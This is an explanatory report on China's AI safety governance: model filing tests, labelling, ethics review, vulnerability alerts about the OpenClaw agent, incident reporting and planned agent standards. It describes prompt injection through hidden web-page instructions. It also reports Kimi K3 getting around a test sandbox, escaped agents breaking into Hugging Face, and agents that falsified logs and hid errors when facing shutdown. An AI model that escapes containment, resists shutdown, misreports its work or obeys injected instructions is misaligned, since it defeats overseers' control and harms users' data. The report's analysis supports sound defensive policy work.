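The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model therefore has to answer some questions about Chinese politics, and its answers must still avoid the 31 risks. This may help explain why GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 responded to Colville with praise for government policy instead of declining to discuss the Uyghurs.

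The pass mark of 90 percent allows one bad answer in ten in the model's raw output, before any other processing. The company also has to screen what users type, using keyword lists or classifiers (models that sort text into categories), so users should see fewer bad answers than turn up in the test.

The main thresholds are the same as in TC260-003, although the 2024 document specified two separate software checks of the answers, one with keywords and one with classifiers. The newer standard adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and rules for models that run on a user's device. It drops the assessment of whether a company's chip supply is secure. Under the 2024 document, a company had to act when a user entered illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day, but now each company sets its own limit.

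The 2025 text is also less strict in form than the table suggests. The 90 percent pass mark and the 5 percent limit on data sources are in the main text, but the sample sizes and the other pass marks are in an appendix of reference methods. A regulator can still use the appendix to judge a filing, but a company has more room to argue for a different method.

### A worked example

Suppose the Shanghai start-up runs the four tests on its model. Human reviewers read 1,000 answers and find one of the 31 risks in 84 of them, so 91.6 percent are acceptable. Software checks another 1,000 and flags 93, so 90.7 percent are acceptable. The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96 percent. It also refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 6 percent.

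The model passes the first three tests and fails the fourth, where the limit is 15 refusals. Under the 2025 standard every result must meet its threshold, so good scores on the other tests cannot offset this failure, and the model's output is non-compliant. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model to answer more often, though this may also produce more bad answers, and the model can give only seven more and still pass the software check.

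The pass marks are totals across all subjects, so a model can pass despite a serious weakness in one of them. If the company writes only the minimum number of questions on terrorism, they make up 50 of the 2,000 general questions and 20 of the 500 that the model should refuse. Random samples from the two sets would contain about 25 and 12 of them. The model could answer all of these badly and lose only 2.5 points on the general test. If it did well on everything else, it would still refuse 96 percent of the questions it should refuse. A CAC reviewer who saw the individual answers would presumably object, but a separate pass mark for each risk would be a more reliable safeguard.

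The company also writes the test questions, which gives it an advantage over an outside examiner. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and does not require the company to keep those questions out of the final test. A model may therefore score well because it has learned the answers to those questions, even if it would handle new ones poorly.

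### What the tests leave out

The tests mostly measure whether a model's answers contain prohibited content, discrimination, or violations of privacy and other rights. In most services, a false answer counts against a model only if it also falls under another risk, such as harmful misinformation. The standard otherwise sets no pass mark for accuracy, though companies are expected to use technical measures to improve it.

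The filing tests do not measure dangerous capabilities, meaning the harm a model could help someone do. A company might include a question about growing a pathogen because the answer could endanger people's health, but the standard doesn't require one. A refusal would also be weak evidence of safety, because the model might still have the knowledge and a user might get it by rephrasing the question or retraining the model. Testing for dangerous capabilities takes experts who try hard to get the dangerous answer. Chinese institutions run such tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, but outside the filing process.

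Like its first draft, the final standard leaves out the 2024 document's warning about dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons. This makes little practical difference because the warning came with no test, but a company preparing its filing no longer finds these dangers mentioned in the main standard for filings.

The tests also assess a model by its answers to questions. An agent can do harm without writing a prohibited sentence, for example by deleting the wrong files or sending a customer's data to a stranger. To find such faults, a tester would have to give the agent tasks and tools and examine what it did. The standard does have one requirement relevant to agents, which is to watch for injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a model's input. But a company can meet it with a monitoring system and records, without showing how often an attack succeeds.

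The largest gap is the exemption for internal use. A developer can use a powerful model inside the company for months without having to put it through any of these tests. The exemption matters little for prohibited content, which does little harm before anyone outside the company reads it, but it matters much more for the other risks of a frontier model.

### Delays and changes to models

Sheehan found that testing delayed some launches in the early days. Judging by the count of filings, the CAC is clearing services faster than before, so the process does not seem to be a general bottleneck now. But the count omits companies that gave up or never applied. Sabio warns foreign companies that filing can affect a product's model, hosting, data flows and launch date. He says a company that leaves filing until the end may find that its foreign model cannot go through the process. His firm has a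 commercial interest in making the procedure look difficult, but the Apple case supports his warning.

Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024. It received Chinese approval for iPhones in July 2026 and for tablets and laptops in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026), carried by the news site bdnews24. Alibaba expected the features to reach Chinese users that December, more than two years after the US launch. The product was also different in China. Apple trained a language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support, having previously relied on other companies' models for its AI features there. The case does not show how much of the delay or the difference is due to filing, since Apple also had to find a Chinese partner while relations between the US and Chinese governments were poor.

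There is less evidence on whether filing changes how Chinese models behave. Colville's trial is consistent with such an effect, but a company might censor a model in the same way because of older rules on online content. A better test would compare the same model before and after filing, but nobody appears to have published one. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the debate over whether China's regulators restrain or help AI companies has drawn mostly on the wording of the rules rather than their implementation.

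In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given fierce competition and the speed at which companies release new models. The CAC's latest notice provides some support for that doubt. Companies had more than 1,100 services on file at the start of September, but the CAC recorded a change to only one filing in the next two months. Developers surely updated more than one model in that time, so most updates probably got only the company's own assessment, if any.

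### Enforcement

Regulators have acted against services that skip the process. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI, the first phase of which covered unfiled models. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that Shanghai authorities directed 15 platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, to remove unfiled AI products and tools for cloning faces and voices without permission. By June 2025, platforms in the city had blocked or removed more than 820,000 items, acted against more than 1,400 accounts and taken down over 2,700 "agents", many of which were probably chatbot characters rather than autonomous systems. The same month, Shanghai's regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a companion app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

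Mondaq finds that penalties across the country mostly concern content and missing filings, as one would expect from the tests. A regulator can easily check whether a service has a filing number or has shown a user something obscene, but would find it much harder to establish that a company's test questions were too easy.

App stores do some of the enforcement. At the end of July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, one leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services, telling developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China, according to Han Kun. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Apple added a page to its developer system for compliance declarations about generative AI apps in mainland China. Phones are also subject to such checks, and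 Apple's official records for recent iPhones list the filing numbers of the AI models they carry. A store can block an unfiled app before anyone downloads it, which the CAC could hardly do alone for every app. But stores check the paperwork and don't repeat the safety tests.

### Labels on AI-generated content

The CAC published binding rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. A service that generates such content must add an explicit label, such as a watermark reading "generated by AI", and an implicit one in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture or sound. The metadata lets other platforms automatically recognise the file as AI-generated.

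Mondaq reports that the main Chinese AI platforms have introduced labels. In Shanghai, more than 30 companies have tested whether they can read each other's implicit labels. The system works best with people who have no reason to evade it, since someone spreading a fake video can crop out the watermark or record the screen to make a new file without the original metadata. Regulators therefore also pursue the people who publish the content. In February 2026 they cracked down on false information that carried no AI label, according to Merits & Tree's bulletin for that month.

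### Ethics review before a project begins

The ethics review measures of 2 April 2026 apply much earlier than filing does, because a committee has to review an AI project before work starts. They can therefore cover research and internal models that will never need a filing number.

According to GMT8 Press's English version of the notice, the committee considers whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that reviews should focus on human well-being, fairness, and whether the system is controllable and trustworthy. Reviews also cover details such as how the developers choose training data. The measures set no numerical pass mark, unlike the generative AI standard, so two committees could reasonably disagree about the same project.

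Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where they could endanger safety or health.

*China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) describes the list in English. The second item closely resembles the test for filing a chatbot, so the Shanghai start-up may need expert approval before it trains its model, as well as CAC approval before it launches. The third could cover an agent that controls medical equipment. But the list has no entry for models that can find software vulnerabilities or help design a pathogen. Such a model would get a second review only if it also fitted one of the three descriptions.

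The experts have 30 days to respond, so researchers have a clearer timetable than companies do for filing. The committee then considers the experts' opinion and makes the final decision. It must recheck the listed projects, generally at least every six months.

Everything else depends on institutions reviewing their own work. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces this principle to the 2023 general rules on science ethics. A company's committee knows the project better than any official could, but its members may work for the people who want the project to go ahead. It is still hard to judge how independent members are in practice, because MIIT started a pilot programme only in May 2026, in provinces and cities that already host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The ministry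 gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as examples of the risks that made the programme necessary.

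## Security alerts and incident response

Filing and ethics review come before a product reaches the public, but people find many of its faults later. To deal with those, Chinese officials mostly use the warning system they built for ordinary software. It starts with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner of a system never intended, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. A warning then passes through four stages:

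1. A researcher, a company or an attacker finds the flaw. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report flaws in them to MIIT within two days.
2. A national database records it. MIIT runs one, the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB). Another is the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD).
3. CNCERT/CC, MIIT or the MSS publishes advice.
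4. Users and companies install an update, change their settings or remove the product.

Under the two-day rule, the state learns of some flaws before users have a fix. This helps defenders prepare, but it would also help anyone in the state planning an attack. Officials find the last stage hardest to control because most of the advice is voluntary and they cannot easily tell who has followed it.

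### OpenClaw in early 2026

OpenClaw is open-source agent software that can run commands, open files and use tools on its owner's computer. Users extend it with plugins called "skills". It spread rapidly in China in early 2026, acquiring the nickname "lobster", and several agencies issued warnings about it within weeks. The table combines accounts from AI Safety in China, the weekly bulletin of the 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心 and Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*.

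| Date in 2026 | Body | What it warned of or recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | MIIT's NVDB | "Relatively high security risks" in certain versions |
| 11 March | MIIT's NVDB | Different dangers in four settings, with six dos and six don'ts |
| Mid-March | CNCERT/CC | Hidden instructions on web pages, misread requests, malicious plugins and known vulnerabilities |
| About a week later | MSS | Use of OpenClaw to spread misinformation |
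| 14–28 April | CNNVD | 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw |
| By mid-May | National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center | Many fake skill packages containing Trojans, malicious programs disguised as useful ones |

MIIT's four settings were offices, software development, personal assistance and financial trading. In offices, the ministry worried most about compromised suppliers and intruders using the agent to get into a company's internal network. Developers could leak details of their systems or lose control of them, and individuals could lose private data. Traders faced mistaken trades or account takeovers.

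A conventional alert can help with only some of the risks on CNCERT/CC's list. An update can fix a known vulnerability, but it cannot reliably prevent injection attacks. For example, an office worker might ask OpenClaw to summarise a web page that contains invisible instructions to send the worker's files to a stranger. The agent receives both the request and the hidden instructions as language, so it may follow the hidden ones. The worker can limit the damage by denying the agent access to important files or by requiring it to ask before it sends anything. Both precautions make the agent less useful, which gives users a reason to skip them.

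The warnings reached a large audience for security advice. The MSS called its advice the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase drew more than 1 million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT/CC's warning more than 100,000 times, according to AI Safety in China. These figures do not measure how many readers changed their settings.

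The 111 vulnerabilities, about seven a day, range from faulty access controls to critical errors in code. The figure counts database entries, and it probably rose partly because so many people were examining OpenClaw. It does not measure how many of the flaws attackers used or how many users were still running an affected version.

There is better evidence of repairs by researchers who worked on the software. A team from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability and published a patch for it, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for auditing OpenClaw's security. The AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT manages, tested cloud providers that host the agent. Intervening with cloud providers is sensible because one provider can set safer defaults for all its customers, while an alert helps only the customers who act on it.

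Promotion of OpenClaw continued throughout. The National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security Technology (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心), in the same bulletin that covered MIIT's March advice, reported that local governments in many parts of the country were issuing policies to support OpenClaw and the one-person companies that people hoped to build with it. Tuya Smart, a cloud company, gave all its staff "digital employees" based on modified versions of the software. Its chief security officer, Liu Longwei, told Xinhua that AI had written 70 percent of the company's code the year before. He acknowledged the extra security pressure and said the company had built six layers of defence.

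Officials could defend both the subsidies and the alerts, because the alerts told people to use OpenClaw carefully but did not ban it. Tuya had the resources to build six layers of defence. A one-person company that adopts OpenClaw because of a local subsidy probably has nobody to build even one, so the subsidies encourage use where protection is likely to be weakest. TC260 soon drafted a guide covering installation through removal, and the planned mandatory standard on agents followed in July.

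### TC260's guide to AI incidents

An alert tells people about a danger in advance. Once something has gone wrong, a company needs a procedure, and TC260 published one on 22 September 2025. Its practice guide, which AI Safety in China describes in detail, is for companies that provide AI services. It sorts incidents into three categories:

- **Content security:** harmful or illegal output. This includes a model that shares techniques for hacking or stealing data.
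- **Data security:** leaks, tampering and data poisoning.
- **Cyberattacks:** for example, someone alters a model or floods a service with traffic until it stops working.

The company then grades the incident by the importance of the service or data affected, the loss to the business and the harm to society. The four levels are especially major, major, significant and general. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be especially major, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be major.

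The response has four steps. Before any incident, the company forms a response team, decides who can make which decisions, trains its staff and runs drills. It also monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, with automatic alerts. During an incident, it sets the incident's level, activates its plan, contains the damage and notifies regulators. Afterwards, it reviews what happened and updates its manuals and training.

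Suppose a travel company's chatbot starts revealing customers' passport numbers. The monitoring software detects the pattern and alerts the response team, which classifies it as a data security incident, probably a major one. The team suspends the chatbot because retraining it would take too long, and reports the incident to the regulator. It later adds the questions that caused the leak to its regular tests. These steps would be familiar to a company with a good plan for ordinary data breaches. AI Safety in China notes that the guide closely parallels China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents.

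The guide is much less useful when the AI system is the attacker. Its three categories mostly cover bad output and damage to the developer's own systems and data, but an unreleased model that breaks out of a test and enters another company's server may leave the developer's own service and data intact. The guide refers only briefly to cyberattacks that use AI and does not mention loss of control, even though version 2.0 of the national framework, issued by the same committee a week earlier, had made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

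### Whether developers must report

The guide is voluntary, although AI Safety in China says it requires companies to notify regulators of significant incidents. The binding duties are in other rules, which cover only some AI incidents.

| What happens | What the company must do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker of a network product learns of a vulnerability in it | Report it to MIIT within two days | Yes, since September 2021 |
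| A public generative AI service produces illegal content | Stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities | Yes, since August 2023 |
| A cybersecurity incident passes the threshold for serious harm | Report within one hour for critical infrastructure, and usually within four hours for other operators | Yes, since November 2025 |
| An AI incident fits TC260's guide | Notify regulators if it is significant | No |
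| A model deceives its testers, or escapes a test without causing serious damage | Nothing specific to AI | No such rule |

Chinese developers therefore have to report some incidents quickly, but there is a gap at the bottom of the table. The third rule covers harm to networks, information systems and data, so it would probably apply if a model shut down a hospital's computers, but is unlikely to apply if the model tried and failed. Such a near miss may be the best warning anyone gets, and aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for that reason.

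One recent near miss became public through foreign testers. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around an isolated test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Moonshot did not respond to questions. The company may have informed Chinese regulators privately, but the binding rules in the table would not clearly have required it to. In November the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng promised disclosure of hazards and incidents, which could close this gap if the eventual rule covers events that cause no harm.

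The revised Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for security failures by operators of critical infrastructure from 1 million to 10 million yuan and made large data leaks a separate violation, as Fang Yu explains in a commentary on the law. Larger fines give operators more reason to prevent leaks, but may also give them more reason to hide leaks unless regulators are more lenient with companies that report early.

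### AI in national emergency planning

AI safety has been in the national emergency plan since February 2025, and TC260's incident guide applied Xi's April 2025 instructions to companies. Comparable arrangements are harder to find for an AI emergency that spreads beyond one company. In such an emergency, officials might have to decide within hours whether to cut off a model that banks, hospitals and power companies all use.

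At a press conference on 26 August 2026, MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin said the ministry would monitor AI risks, share information about them and handle reported problems. He also promised a dedicated database of vulnerabilities in AI products, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸工信部副部長：中國已經有近200項人工智慧關鍵標準成功研製*. The plans were for the five years to 2030 and came at the end of remarks mostly about chips, robots and investment. A separate database would be useful because a conventional entry names a faulty version and a fix, and a model's tendency to obey hidden instructions may not have a fix or be limited to one version.

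In *People's Daily* on 1 December, Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, called for regular consultations on risk, joint supervision by several departments, and emergency drills. Some drills may already take place, because his verb, 健全, can mean to improve something as well as to complete it. But he still treated the system as unfinished 19 months after Xi's instruction.

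Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have outlined a fourth version of their model AI law, which would require developers of foundation models to monitor for catastrophic crises that begin with loss of control or with one failure setting off others. A rival group at the China University of Political Science and Law also wants emergency procedures for extreme risks, according to AI Safety in China. A statutory duty, if the legislature adopted one, would go further than TC260's guide.

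### Wang Lihong's five challenges

By the autumn of 2026, security officials had a more urgent problem than badly configured agents. Some frontier models had become very good at finding flaws in software, and one of the best known was Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five challenges at a press conference ahead of Cybersecurity Week. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) gives them as follows:

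1. AI has inherent weaknesses. Its reasoning is opaque, and a tiny change in the input can produce a wrong answer, so it is hard to use where mistakes are costly.
2. Frontier models are overturning the old approach to security, and extreme loss of control has begun to appear as a risk.
3. Agents are moving from answering questions to taking action. An attacker who captures one like OpenClaw can use it to enter a network, launch attacks or spy.
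4. People misuse AI to spread illegal information or to do unethical work in biology and genetics. Wang also put falling demand for traditional labour under this heading.
5. "Individual countries" practise technological hegemony through export controls, false test reports about other countries' models, and training data that carries their values.

The second challenge matters most for the alert system. Wang said that traditional defence relies on repairing vulnerabilities and fixed rules. Alerts fit that approach because they tell users which flaws to repair. If a model can find flaws faster than people can fix them, a correct warning may still come too late. Wang did not propose a replacement in either 界面's account or the English one from Global Times.

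Some foreign tests may well be unfair to Chinese models, but her complaint about false test reports could lead officials to expect foreign testers to smear Chinese companies. They would then have less reason to follow up a result like the one on Kimi K3, even if it is accurate.

### Chen Yixin on Mythos, and what he proposed

Twelve days later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a long article in the CAC's magazine. He listed six risks, in this order: political security, cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign technology controls, social governance, and war. Under cyberattacks, he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen said such capabilities put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk, but he did not claim that anyone had used either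 model against China.

He had reason to worry about the capability. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, had warned that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. Martin adds that reports of vulnerabilities have since reached record levels, but that nobody has yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

Chen treats the danger as mainly foreign, and his article does not discuss China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies. But a few days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used its Claude model to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students can do this, attackers inside China may also threaten the country's infrastructure, and they could use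 Chinese models as easily as American ones.

Most coverage concentrated on the warnings, but Chen also made proposals. His first was to uphold the party's leadership over the internet and data, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. The others were more practical:

- **Coordination:** departments should work together on AI security and build it into their work in other fields. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that he wants stronger security reviews.
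- **Early warning:** the state should set up a platform to supervise AI security and monitor risks.
- **Advice:** the authorities should close loopholes promptly and regularly publish guides for companies and government departments, as Lianhe Zaobao reports.
- **Technology:** China should do more research on chips, development frameworks and application software.
- **Law:** legislators should move faster on specific rules for AI research, development, use and oversight.

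The MSS can already do the third of these by itself, as it did with its lobster manual. The supervision platform would be the most important addition. China Daily and Lianhe Zaobao do not say who would run it, when it would start, or whether it would monitor networks, AI services or the models that companies are still testing. Only monitoring models during testing would give much warning of a Chinese model with capabilities like those of Mythos.

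The proposals also show how a security minister applies the development and security formula. In the opening translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline. His plan includes research on domestic chips as a security measure. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that he did not mention that week's calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow the development of frontier models. A slowdown would be hard to reconcile with his article, which treats falling behind as one of the dangers.

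### Tighter control or faster defence

Some Chinese experts want to restrict what AI systems may do before companies use them more widely. Liang Hongwei, a senior technical expert at Alibaba Cloud, told Xinhua that letting employees run OpenClaw without rules weakens a company's control over its own security. He recommends running it in the cloud, which is good advice for many small firms, although Alibaba Cloud has a commercial interest because it sells this service. According to Global Times, Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in January 2026 that computers can never be entirely free of design flaws, so the security limits of any AI system built on them are uncertain. Regulators therefore need ways to measure AI safety, supervise it and deal with failures. Wu does not want to stop deployment, because he thinks the country that spreads AI most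 efficiently through its economy will win the competition, but he also thinks people will not use systems they cannot trust.

In April 2026, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University joined foreign scientists in London in a statement, which 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) summarises. They warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, and asked countries to work together on prevention. On that timetable, new laws and standards would probably come too late to prevent the first attacks.

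In an essay for the Central Party School's newspaper, Han Honggui, dean of computer science at Beijing University of Technology, argues for using AI in cyber defence. He says that defence is too slow and manual, and that AI can rewrite malicious code so that it no longer matches the samples security software looks for. Han wants systems that predict attacks and adapt to them, which organisations could buy as a service. He also wants to protect AI models against poisoned data and hidden triggers, but AI Safety in China observes that his proposals do little to prevent misuse. Chen Kai and colleagues, writing in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also see AI as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, and expect it to change how government, researchers and companies work together.

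Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi An Xin, told 中国电子报 (2026) that AI needs guardrails, clear red lines and tighter control over permissions, and that defenders must also "use AI to fight AI". His company would profit from either policy. Still, the combination makes sense, because a defensive agent needs wide access to a network to protect it, and an attacker who takes over that agent gets the same access.

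After escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company analysed what they had done using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. It did so after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Standard. This case supports the argument for giving defenders capable models with few restrictions. But GLM-5.2 helped to investigate a break-in that had already happened, while Han's proposal depends on AI stopping attacks as they occur. That is harder because the system has to act within minutes and a false alarm could shut down a working hospital or power station.

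## Rules and standards for AI agents

The CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI deal mainly with the content a model produces and the data companies use to train it. For agents, officials also have to decide what a program may open, change, send or buy, and who can stop it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) attributes the new dangers of agents to their high autonomy and elevated permissions. The dangers it lists are leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour. Autonomy means that nobody reviews each step. Permissions, the access a user grants to files, accounts and other programs, determine how much damage an unreviewed step can do. A regulator can limit permissions without understanding how a model reasons.

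### The guidelines of 8 May 2026

The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued their policy on agents as "implementation opinions", which set out what the government wants from officials and companies and normally carry no penalties of their own. Outlook India reports that developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. For example, if a travel-booking agent starts buying tickets that nobody asked for, its developer should have software that detects the purchases, and ways to pause the agent, refuse further payments and cancel the tickets. Because the duty is to improve these abilities, it is hard to say when a company has failed to meet it.

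Developers must also protect agents against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system flaws. Users have a right to know what an agent decides by itself, and they keep the final decision. This is easy to apply to a single large purchase but harder when an agent makes hundreds of small choices an hour, because a user who had to confirm each one would save little effort. The sensible solution is for the user to set limits in advance and confirm only the serious steps, though this requires someone to define which steps are serious.

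The same text promotes agents. It names 19 priority scenarios, according to HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), in fields such as energy, agriculture, public transport, healthcare, the judiciary and banking. The CAC official said the drafters wanted successful uses to encourage innovation and so lead to more uses. The goal of 70 percent adoption by 2027, which City News Service attributes to the guidelines, is the existing "AI Plus" target. That target also counts smart devices, so China could reach it with far fewer than 70 percent of firms using agents.

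Healthcare is both a priority for promoting agents and one of the high-risk fields subject to mandatory standards, filing and recalls. The three agencies could reasonably argue that strict rules make it safe to promote agents there, but that argument holds only if the rules take effect before the agents are deployed.

Officials also care who owns the technology. Just over two weeks before the guidelines appeared, China's foreign investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The paper concludes that Beijing now treats agents as strategically sensitive.

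### TC260's study and its new working group

In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page study of agent safety, which AI Safety in China summarises. The study divides an agent's work into four capabilities. Perception is taking in requests, files and web pages, planning is breaking a task into steps, memory is keeping information for later, and action is using tools. Across these capabilities TC260 identifies 11 threats and proposes countermeasures for each. Most are everyday operational dangers, including these three:

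- **Data leaks.** A manager asks an agent to compare salaries. A week later she asks it to write a memo to all staff, and it includes a figure it remembers from the first task.
- **Unauthorised tool use.** An employee asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent has an administrator's access, so it deletes the company's backups.
- **Cascading failures.** A purchasing agent misreads an order for 100 boxes as 1,000. A warehouse agent then rents extra space and a finance agent moves money to pay for it, although both of them worked correctly with the information they had.

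All of these examples can happen without an attacker. A company could prevent the first two by restricting what the agent remembers and what it may delete, and could catch the third by having a person check large orders before one agent passes them to the next.

The countermeasures include "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints" and "system intervention mechanisms", which AI Safety in China takes as a sign of some concern about losing human control. This is weak evidence, because the same measures also stop ordinary mistakes. But the two dangers can overlap. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, a paper from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned phone company China Mobile, put 10 frontier models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight showed misalignment rates above 65 percent. Agents that thought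 someone might shut them down falsified logs and hid errors, and models with stronger reasoning did no better. The researchers designed the dilemmas to be hard, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an agent misbehaves in normal office work. But the falsified logs and hidden errors do show that a company should not rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

TC260 also proposes eight standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one to two years. They include standards on testing agents, on connections between agents, on several agents working together, and on classifying applications by security. A basic security framework is first on the list and, according to AI Safety in China, the most likely to appear soon.

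Much of this work will fall to Working Group 9 (WG9), which TC260 set up for AI security at a meeting in Zhuhai between 31 March and 3 April. The group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens, according to *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by SESEC, a European standards expert's office in China. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. His appointment gives people who build and test advanced models a larger role in writing the standards, although the CAC still guides TC260.

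### Appendix 2 of the national framework

Version 3.0 of the national framework followed in September. Its appendix "Agentic AI risk management framework" is nine pages long in Chinese, the longest of the three appendices. Such a framework normally sets out how to find risks, judge their size, treat them and check the results. For an agent, the checks have to continue after launch because each new tool changes what it can do.

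The main text of version 3.0 divides the risks of agents into four groups. The examples in the table are invented.

| Group | What TC260 includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation, too much authority | An agent keeps a departed manager's access and opens the payroll |
| Reasoning and planning | Misread intentions, straying from the task, hijacked goals | Told to "clear" an inbox, an agent deletes messages that needed a reply |
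| Use of tools | Hijacked or poisoned tools, false replies from tools, overloaded resources | A currency tool returns a wrong rate and the agent pays the wrong sum |
| Memory | Badly kept, distorted, contaminated or stolen memories | An agent stores a wrong delivery address and uses it for months |

Three of the groups resemble planning, action and memory in the earlier study. The list has no separate group for perception, but it adds identity and permissions, which is useful because companies have long experience of controlling who has access to what. Xinhua notes that the OWASP Foundation, an international software security group, also counts hijacked goals and misused tools among the core threats from agents.

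TC260 also changed its principle on preventing loss of control, which now lists loss of control over agents' behaviour as a prominent risk. The principle and the appendix, like the rest of the framework, are not binding.

### The planned mandatory standard

Only one of the planned documents would set binding safety requirements for agents in general. 国家标准委's *关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a Standardization Administration notice dated 27 June 2026, approved the project. The agent standard is first on a list of 29 planned mandatory standards, which also covers heated cigarettes, farm trailers and electric wheelchairs. It is the only one with a planned English version, perhaps because officials want foreign companies and standards bodies to read it.

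The CAC is in charge of the standard and TC260 is the responsible committee. China Mobile leads the drafting, with the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT/CC. The notice allows 18 months, so the standard is due at the end of December 2027. Companies usually get time to adapt after a mandatory standard comes out, so this one may not bind them until 2028, after the deadline for the 70 percent adoption target. If the government meets both schedules, many organisations will have installed agents before the binding requirements exist, and some will have to change or replace those agents.

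According to SESEC, the planned standard would cover an agent's identity, its access to system functions and tools, and its collection and use of data. It would require human intervention in high-risk operations, logging, continuous monitoring, protection of inputs and outputs, and ways to block abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down in an emergency. It would apply to agents that use tools on phones, computers and wearable devices or in the cloud, and to their manufacturers, developers and operators.

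Some of those TC260 consulted object to a mandatory standard. They say the definition of an agent is unclear, the technology is immature, and binding rules this early could hinder innovation. The definition is a real problem because ordinary software that files invoices by a fixed script also uses tools, so a loose definition would burden thousands of harmless programs. The immaturity argument is weaker. Although models change every few months, access limits, logs and off switches are decades old, and a company can use them with any model.

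The standard's strictness will depend on details that are not in the summary. For example, the emergency shutdown requirement needs a time limit, because a shutdown that takes an hour is of little use against an agent that can empty an account in a minute. The standard may also leave out models that a laboratory is still testing, since it covers applications that meet users' needs.

### Whether it would be the world's first

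According to Outlook India, Brian Tse, founder of the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters that the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Concordia is a member of WG9, so he knows the project well but is not independent of it.

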